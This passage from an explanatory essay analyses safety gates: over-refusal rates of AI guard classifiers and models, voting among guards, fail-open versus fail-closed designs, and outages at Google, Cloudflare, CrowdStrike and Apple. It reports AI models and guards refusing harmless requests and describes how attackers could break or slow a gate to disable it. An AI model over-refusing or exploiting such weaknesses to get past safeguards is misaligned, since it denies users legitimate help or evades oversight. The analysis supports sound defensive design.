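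These rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because the harmless requests were deliberately similar to harmful ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the adjustable layers to block only 1% of a separate collection of general instructions, yet the middle probe blocked 26% of the matched requests. They repeated the experiment with Llama 2, but it refused half of the matched requests with no safeguards and all of them with the full stack, which left nothing to compare. The results are a good reason to test a complete stack before using it, but they are a poor guide to a large company's safeguards because they come from two small, old models and cover only the rule that lets any layer refuse.

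### Which layer did the refusing

An operator who measured only the whole system could easily misjudge the two text filters. With a filter installed, the system refused 8% of harmless requests, and the operator might blame the filter even though the model made all of those refusals.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found a simple way to distinguish a guard's blocks from the model's refusals. When the guard blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never answers. Anyone who runs the system can therefore count the guard's blocks by searching for that message, then count the model's refusals among the remaining responses.

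In the researchers' tests on harmful requests, the guard's share of all refusals depended on what it could read. When it read the requests as users would send them, it blocked 28 to 30 out of 100, and the model refused another 34 to 44, so the guard's share was 41% to 45%. The share rose to 99% when the researchers gave the guard a plain version of the requests, which it wouldn't have in real use. It fell to 0% when the request was in a part of the message the guard couldn't read.

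In one of those cases, the guard contributed nothing, but the system still refused 91 of 100 harmful requests. Its operator could easily have believed that it had two working checks. If the operator later switched to a more permissive model, it would find out that it had only one.

Zhang and colleagues also counted the blocks of three guards on harmless requests, leaving out the model's own refusals.

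| Guard | Harmful requests blocked | Difficult harmless requests blocked | Ordinary harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100% | 78% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81% | 10% | 1% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 99% | 76% | 14% |

The researchers didn't combine these guards, but the voting formula gives a rough idea of the result. If the guards' mistakes were independent, a majority vote of the three would miss about 0.2% of the harmful requests and block about 2% of the ordinary harmless ones. Blocking a request whenever any guard objected would stop 26% of the ordinary ones. A majority vote therefore looks attractive, but its benefit depends heavily on independence. If WildGuard and GuardReasoner-VL objected to the same ordinary requests, a majority vote would block about 13% of them.

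A majority vote of the three guards would block about 63% of difficult harmless requests even if their mistakes were independent, while Llama Guard 3 alone blocks 10%. Two of the guards are wrong on these requests more than half the time and can outvote the one that is usually right. An operator who adopts voting could see a large improvement on ordinary traffic and still make the gate worse for security researchers or chemists.

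### Requiring several people to approve

The arithmetic is the same for people. If three officials all have to approve a request, each has a veto, which makes them a 1-out-of-3 gate. Suppose each official wrongly approves 20% of harmful requests and wrongly rejects 10% of legitimate ones, and they decide independently. (These rates are invented.)

| Approvals needed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests rejected |
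|---|---|---|
| One official decides alone | 20% | 10% |
| All three | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Any one of three | 48.8% | 0.1% |

Every extra veto adds false refusals. If four departments could each reject an export licence, and each wrongly rejected one sound application in ten, 34% of sound applications would fail. Absences have a similar effect. If three officials are each away 5% of the time, approvals that need all three are held up about 14% of the time, while approvals that need any two are held up less than 1% of the time.

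Requiring several people to agree before anyone can *stop* an operation has the opposite effect. Under the rule in the last row of the table, all three people must agree to stop an operation, so one person who sees no problem is enough to let it continue. This makes wrongful shutdowns very rare but lets nearly half of the harmful operations continue. Error rates for approval rules and stopping rules therefore need to be calculated separately.

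People may also be less independent of one another than machines. Three officials often read the same file, which may begin with a software recommendation. If the second and third follow the first, three signatures protect no better than one and take longer to collect. Asking each official to record a decision before seeing the others' would prevent this, but wouldn't correct an error in the file.

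### When an extra check helps both errors

The best evidence for combining different methods comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who compared pairs of detectors for weapons-related requests. They used a probe that reads the protected model's internal activity and two separate classifiers of different sizes. They set every detector and every pair to refuse 0.1% of a collection of real conversations, so that any improvement would appear as fewer missed violations.

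With their scores averaged, the probe and the larger classifier missed far fewer harmful exchanges than either did alone. Pairing the two classifiers helped only modestly, because they tended to make the same mistakes. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to test it, which inflates the results, but equal weights did almost as well for the best pair. An operator with such a pair could raise its threshold slightly and have fewer errors of both kinds than with one detector.

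Improving a check can reduce both kinds of error without adding more checks. Anthropic's older system had one classifier for the user's question and another for the model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the question, and refusals fell from 0.073% of real traffic to 0.038%. Paid testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts on the new version, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the old one. At the old rate they would have found about four, so the drop in serious weaknesses could be due to chance. Adding the low-compute first stage later left both error rates almost unchanged.

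Another way to combine two checks is to let each decide the cases it handles well. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* for requests that could help with cyberattacks. A probe that needs little computation allows or refuses the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to a language model. On short prompts, the probe and the language model each missed 8.6% of attacks, but the probe wrongly flagged 7% of harmless security questions and the language model 14%.

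Using the language model for about 8% of requests gave a lower combined error than using either check alone, but the margins of error were wide. The combined error also counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, so a lower value doesn't prove that both kinds of error fell.

Majority voting works only among checks that detect the same thing. If one classifier detects malware and another detects questions about dangerous biological viruses, the second can't usefully vote on malware. Each must therefore be able to refuse a request on its own, so their false refusals add up. If three such classifiers each wrongly refuse a different 0.05% of requests, together they wrongly refuse 0.15%.

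Checks that do look for the same thing need to be updated separately. Hauge and colleagues list maintenance and modifications among the causes of shared failures in oil and gas equipment, and a software company can modify every copy of a check within minutes. Suppose the operator of the three independent checks from the first example updates one of them, and the update makes it refuse everything. Under majority voting, the gate then refuses a legitimate operation only if at least one of the other two checks also refuses it, so false refusals rise from 0.03% to about 2%. If the operator had installed the update on all three at once, the gate would have refused every operation.

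## Whether a broken gate should block everything or let everything through

An operator has to decide in advance what will happen to waiting operations if its gate breaks. A gate that fails closed blocks everything when it breaks, which adds to the service's downtime. Suppose a service works 99.99% of the time, and every request to it passes through a gate that works 99.9% of the time. If the two break independently, a request succeeds only when both are working, which is 0.9999 × 0.999, or about 99.89% of the time. Users lose roughly 9.6 hours of service a year, instead of the 0.9 hours they would lose from the service's own failures.

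No improvement to the service can raise availability above 99.9%, because the gate alone is down for almost nine hours a year. With ten such gates in a row, users would lose access for about 88 hours a year.

If the gate fails open, users lose only the service's 0.9 hours, but nothing checks their requests while the gate is down. The table shows the effect on a gate that misses 10% of violations and wrongly refuses 0.05% of legitimate operations when it works. (These rates are invented.)

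| | Violations missed | Legitimate operations refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gate never breaks | 10% | 0.05% |
| Gate fails open | 10.09% | 0.05% |
| Gate fails closed | 9.99% | 0.15% |

Letting everything through when the gate breaks (failing open) hardly changes the share of violations missed, because the gate misses far more through ordinary errors than during outages. Blocking everything (failing closed) triples the share of legitimate operations refused. An operator could spend months making a classifier more accurate and lose the benefit in one nine-hour outage.

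These figures assume that violators don't know when the gate is down. If they time a tenth of their attempts to coincide with outages, a gate that fails open misses 19% of violations instead of 10.09%.

### Applying the cost rule to a broken gate

The cost rule compares each operation's probability of being a violation with a threshold. A broken gate can't estimate that probability for each operation, so the best estimate for all of them is the base rate. The gate should therefore fail open if the base rate is below the threshold, and fail closed if it is above. (Anthropic faced the same calculation in June 2026, when it couldn't tell which users were foreign.)

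Suppose a bank handles 10,000 payments an hour, of which 10 are fraudulent, and a missed fraud is 99 times as harmful as a false refusal. The threshold is 1% and the base rate is 0.1%. Failing closed for an hour turns away 9,990 honest payments, which does 9,990R of harm, where R is again the harm of one false refusal. Failing open lets through 10 frauds, which does 990R of harm, about a tenth as much.

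The answer changes if criminals notice the outage. At about 101 frauds an hour, failing open and failing closed do equal harm, and above that rate the bank should fail closed. It should also fail closed if each missed violation is 9,999 times as harmful as a false refusal, even if nobody takes advantage of the outage.

R also depends on how long the outage lasts. A customer whose payment fails for two minutes can try again, but three hours of failed payments could cost a shop most of an afternoon's sales. An operator might reasonably block everything at first, then let everything through if the repair takes longer than expected.

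### Google's quota check

On 12 June 2025, a broken gate disrupted Gmail, Google Drive, Google Meet and Google Cloud, the computing service that Google rents to other companies. Requests to Google's cloud services pass through this gate, a program called Service Control. It helps check that each request has permission and that the customer hasn't used up its quota, the amount of a service it may use. Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), explains how Service Control failed.

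Google had added a new quota check to Service Control on 29 May. It released the code one region at a time, but this never tested the faulty part, which ran only when a certain kind of policy called for it, and no such policy existed yet. The check had no error handling for missing data. It also had no feature flag, a setting that would have let engineers turn it on for Google's internal projects first.

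At about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, an automated update added a policy with blank fields. Google's database copied the policy to every region within seconds. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) describes how Service Control read the policy, tried to use data that didn't exist and crashed. Around the world, it restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. The new check had an off switch, which Google calls a "red-button". The switch was ready to use about 25 minutes after the incident began and in place everywhere after about 40, and smaller regions began to recover.

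In some larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database holding the policies. Programs can avoid this by waiting a random time before they retry, and longer after each failure, but Service Control didn't do this. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some of the traffic to other databases. The worst-affected region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

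Google said the main incident lasted three hours, according to Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), a record of the company's status updates. That is more than three times the downtime that 99.99% availability allows in a year. Infrastructure that customers were already running kept working. Ventrata, whose web checkout depended on Google's cloud, warned that some orders and payments might not go through, and reported about an hour and a half later that its services had mostly recovered.

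Google promised to redesign Service Control so that if "a corresponding check fails, Service Control can still serve API requests", which are the messages programs use to ask for a service. Engineers had done this by hand on 12 June, when they bypassed the new check to restore service.

Failing open makes sense for quotas. If nobody enforces them for three hours, some customers will use more than their allowance, and Google can usually charge them or slow them down later. A runaway program could overload a service that other customers share, but refusing everyone would be more harmful.

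The same reasoning doesn't apply to permission checks, because a request without permission might be an attempt to read another company's files. Google's report doesn't specify which of Service Control's checks will fail open. Google's plan to isolate the checks is useful either way, because a fault in a quota check would no longer take down the permission checks.

### A bot detector without its file

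Cloudflare (2025) described an outage of about the same length on 18 November that year. Cloudflare passes visitors' requests to its customers' websites and filters out attacks. One check scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, and customers can block requests based on that score. The check relies on a file listing the traits it uses. Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network.

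That morning, a change to database permissions caused the query that builds the file to return duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 traits, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200, and the software crashed. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) found that the errors occurred when the bot check tried to evaluate requests and were not caused by network connection problems.

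Different parts of Cloudflare's system failed in different ways.

| Part of the system | What happened |
|---|---|
| Newer software for website traffic | Returned an error for requests that depended on the bot check |
| Older software for website traffic | Kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero |
| Access, which controls logins to companies' applications | Refused most new logins but left people who were already logged in alone |
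| Email Security, which filters spam and other unwanted mail | Kept delivering mail, with less accurate spam detection |

Cloudflare saw no critical effect on customers from Email Security's partial failure, and it later reviewed the messages its software had failed to move automatically. Access caused much more disruption, but none of the failed logins let anybody into an application. Both behaviours suit what the checks protect. The bot check is harder to defend, because a news site would probably rather have a few hours of extra bots than no readers.

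Cloudflare restored most traffic after three hours by replacing the bad file with an older one. It promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, to add more global switches for turning features off, and to review how its traffic software behaves after errors.

### A security update that crashed Windows

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which watches a computer for signs of an attack and can block malicious programs. On 19 July 2024 the company sent Windows computers an update that made them crash. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it withdrew the update after 78 minutes.

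The update contained new rules for detecting attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traced the crash to the definition for this type of rule, which listed 21 inputs when Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon never tried to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value, so Falcon read memory past the end of its input list and crashed Windows.

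CrowdStrike had several checks that could have caught this, but its tests accepted any value for the 21st input, and the program that validated new rules relied on Falcon supplying all 21. Several rules of the same type had already worked without trouble.

A crashed computer blocks every operation, including legitimate ones, so Falcon in effect failed closed. Withdrawing the update protected computers that hadn't received it but didn't repair the others. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online.

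CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and added a check that stops the software from reading past the end of the list. It also began testing every new rule in the component that runs it, releasing rules in stages, and letting customers choose when and where to install them.

Google, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare all treated data less cautiously than code. Google had released its new quota check region by region, but the policy that triggered the fault reached every region in seconds. CrowdStrike tested new versions of Falcon on its own computers and then with early adopters, and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but its detection rules skipped those stages. Cloudflare was updating its database gradually, but it sent the resulting file to every machine. All three companies had a reason to send data quickly, since quotas apply worldwide and attackers keep changing their methods.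 But data can make a program do something it has never done before, so it can be as dangerous as new code.

### When a gate is slow instead of dead

A gate can be designed to fail open and still block people. On 12 November 2020, the day Apple released a new version of its Mac operating system, developers found that apps hung when they tried to open them. *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (Tsai, 2020) collects their reports. The apps hung only while the Macs were connected to the internet, and one developer fixed the problem by blocking the connection to a particular Apple server.

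Macs used that server to check whether Apple had revoked an app developer's certificate, for example because somebody had used it to sign malicious software. Apple had designed the check to let the app open if the Mac was offline. Daring Fireball (2020) explained that Apple apparently hadn't allowed for a server that the Mac could reach but that didn't respond. *Identifying and Managing Apple OCSP*, a support page from the Mac management company Addigy, describes the same behaviour. If the server is unreachable, the Mac skips the check, but if the server is slow, apps open very slowly or not at all.

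A system whose gate fails open needs a time limit, after which it treats a missing answer as a failure and lets the request through. The limit matters more on a busy server. If 100 requests arrive each second and each waits 30 seconds for a broken gate, 3,000 are waiting at any moment, and the server may run out of memory. A one-second limit reduces that number to 100.

Apple blamed a mistake in its server settings, made worse by a separate mistake in its content delivery network, which distributes data to users. According to 9to5Mac's *Recent server outage reveals potential Mac privacy concerns*, Apple also said its check for known malware was unaffected. It promised to encrypt the certificate check, protect it against server failures and let users opt out within a year.

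By March 2022, Apple had partly kept its promises. The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple should help Ukraine by fulfilling its promises* (2022) reported that Macs now kept the result of a check for 12 hours instead of five minutes, so most launches didn't need the server. The checks were encrypted and seemed to run in the background without delaying apps, but there was still no opt-out. Tsai's *Apple Memory Holes OCSP Preference* (2023) noted that all three promises had disappeared from Apple's support page by September 2023. A later version of the page, *Safely open apps on your Mac*, doesn't include them either.

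### When a gate keeps running but refuses wrongly

Cloudflare's older software shows why a rule about failing open or closed isn't enough. It gave every request a score of zero without crashing, so customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots turned away large numbers of human visitors. A gate that fails open only after an error would have kept refusing them, because the software raised no error.

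An operator could look for a sudden rise in refusals instead. If a gate normally refuses one request in 1,000 and starts refusing half, something has probably gone wrong. But refusals also rise during an attack, when most of the extra ones may be correct. Cloudflare's engineers at first mistook their own fault for an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again as good and bad files alternated. If a gate opened automatically whenever refusals rose, an attacker could open it by sending enough bad requests. It would be safer for a sudden rise to alert an engineer or restore the previous version of the gate.

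OpenAI's coding tool Codex has a cautious version of such an alarm. Codex does routine work in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and needs approval for actions outside it. A second AI agent can review these requests in the user's place. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex stops and warns the user after three refusals in a row, or after 10 in the last 50 reviews within the same turn. This keeps the coding agent from repeatedly retrying, and it would also quickly reveal a reviewer that had begun to refuse everything. However, a reviewer that wrongly refused one action in ten would usually stay below the limit.

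Codex also treats a failure to answer differently from a refusal. *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex blocks an action if the reviewer takes too long. But OpenAI's software tells the coding agent that a timeout alone doesn't show the action is unsafe. After a real refusal, it tells the agent not to try to get the same result another way. Failing closed causes fairly little disruption here because routine work in the sandbox doesn't need the reviewer and can continue.

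### What an attacker gains by breaking the gate

Outages such as Google's and Cloudflare's may make failing closed look worse than it is. Users notice within minutes when a gate blocks everything, and the company has to explain what happened. If the gate lets everything through instead, the service seems to be working, and nobody may connect a later theft with the hour when the check was off. The public record therefore probably contains too few cases in which failing open did harm.

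The main objection to failing open is that it gives attackers a reason to break the gate. A thief who can't fool a bank's fraud detector may be able to flood it with requests until it stops responding. If the bank then accepts every payment, the thief can send thousands of fraudulent ones, far more than the 101 an hour at which failing closed became the better choice. If the attacker chooses when the gate fails, the bank can't rely on the usual base rate of fraud. A time limit has the same weakness, because the attacker only needs to make the gate slow.

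In 2022 tests, The Eclectic Light Company found that blocking two server addresses turned off Apple's certificate check with little effect on the Mac. Some people do this to protect their privacy, but malicious software with enough control over the Mac could do it too.

Failing open would also be risky for CrowdStrike. Falcon starts early when a computer starts so that it can catch malware that also starts early. If Windows always continued without Falcon after a crash, an attacker who knew how to crash Falcon could leave the computer unprotected. The check CrowdStrike added is safer because it prevents this kind of crash without turning off the rest of Falcon.

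But an attacker can also exploit a gate that fails closed. Someone who wants to extort money from a shop, or shut it down for a day, can break the gate and let it block the customers. Operators therefore have to consider what attackers are likely to want. A bank account mostly attracts thieves, who gain if the gate fails open, while someone attacking a public information site may only want to take it offline.

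A gate that fails closed may not keep everything out for long, because people look for ways around it during an outage. After Cloudflare's outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected organisations, including what emergency routing changes they had made, who had approved them, whether they planned to undo them, and whether staff had moved work to personal devices. Without a planned fallback, a company whose gate fails closed can end up with several improvised ways around it, some of which may remain after the gate is working again.

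### Keeping the last policy that worked

If new data would break a gate, the gate can often keep using the old data instead of blocking everything or letting everything through. To do this, it loads each new version separately, tests it, and replaces the old one only if the new one works. Cloudflare ended its outage by manually restoring an earlier file. If its software had rejected the oversized file and kept the previous one, most visitors would probably have noticed nothing.

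The gate then misses only what has changed since the last good version. A bot detector with an hour-old file lacks the last dozen updates but still recognises most of the bots it did an hour earlier. With permissions, the missing change could be an important one, such as the removal of access for an employee who has just been dismissed. Similarly, a Mac that stores the result of a certificate check for 12 hours may keep opening an app after Apple has revoked the developer's certificate. An operator can limit this risk by setting an expiry time, which should be shorter if an outdated permission could do more harm.

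Old data does not help if the fault is in new code, or if the new policy loads properly but contains a mistake. A policy that accidentally bars every customer may pass every technical test.

### Failing open only where little is at stake

A gate that performs several checks can treat their failures differently. Under the cost rule, it should fail open for checks where violations are rare and each missed one does little harm, such as quotas, and fail closed for checks that prevent serious harm, such as logins to a hospital's records. The size of the transaction can matter too. Sweden's agreement on offline card payments allows purchases of essential goods only up to a set amount, which limits what a thief can take.

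A broken gate can also treat people differently depending on whether they have already passed its checks. During an outage, Cloudflare's Access refused new logins but let people who had already logged in continue. An intruder who had logged in before the outage could have stayed too, but causing the outage wouldn't have helped a new intruder get in.

For AI models, a third possibility is to send requests to a weaker model. If a classifier for weapons-related questions broke, the company could send every request to a model that isn't capable enough to need the classifier. Users would get worse answers for a while, and an attacker would gain little by breaking the classifier. This works only if the company has enough spare capacity to serve everyone on the weaker model at once.

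### Releasing changes in stages

Suppose CrowdStrike had planned to send its July update to 1% of computers, to another 9% an hour later, and to the rest an hour after that. The first group would have crashed, but the company could have stopped there and spared the other 99%.

Staging also delays good updates. If a company sends 1,000 updates a year and one of them is disastrous, staging prevents most of that disaster but delays the other 999 updates by two hours for most customers. This is worthwhile unless the delays together do more harm than staging prevents. For most updates, a two-hour delay does no harm, because nobody tries the attack that the update protects against on the customer during that time. An operator could shorten the stages for an urgent threat.

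Staging catches a fault only if the early stages trigger it. Google's region-by-region release missed the quota bug because no policy used the new code. CrowdStrike's earlier rules had worked for months because none of them needed the 21st input. Engineers can deal with this by testing unusual data, such as blank fields, and by releasing both data and code in stages. After its outage, Google promised to roll out data gradually even if the business needs it everywhere almost at once.

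Gradual changes can also make a fault harder to diagnose. Cloudflare's network kept failing and recovering because some of its database servers had received the permissions change and others hadn't, so each new file might be good or bad. The company should be able to see which machines have which version, or it may mistake a partial release for an attack.

### Switching the check off from outside

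Google's off switch shortened its outage, but it took 40 minutes to reach every region. A switch that engineers had prepared and practised using might have worked faster. An off switch also has to work when other systems don't. Google's status page depended on the infrastructure that had failed, so the company took about an hour to post its first report, and some customers' own monitoring failed as well. Cloudflare's customers had trouble changing their settings because the control panel's login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's bot check, which wasn't loading.

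Codex's override is partly exposed to the same problem. A user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the same reviewer checks the retry and can refuse it again. This protects against a user who approves something dangerous, but it may not help if the reviewer is faulty. The user then needs a way around the reviewer, such as changing the settings so that Codex asks a person instead.

An off switch is also a target, since anyone who steals access to it can disable the gate without breaking it. Requiring two people to use the switch makes this harder but slows the response. Operators can reduce the danger by building a switch that restores the last working policy instead of removing the check. Most of the gate's protection would then remain even if a thief used the switch.
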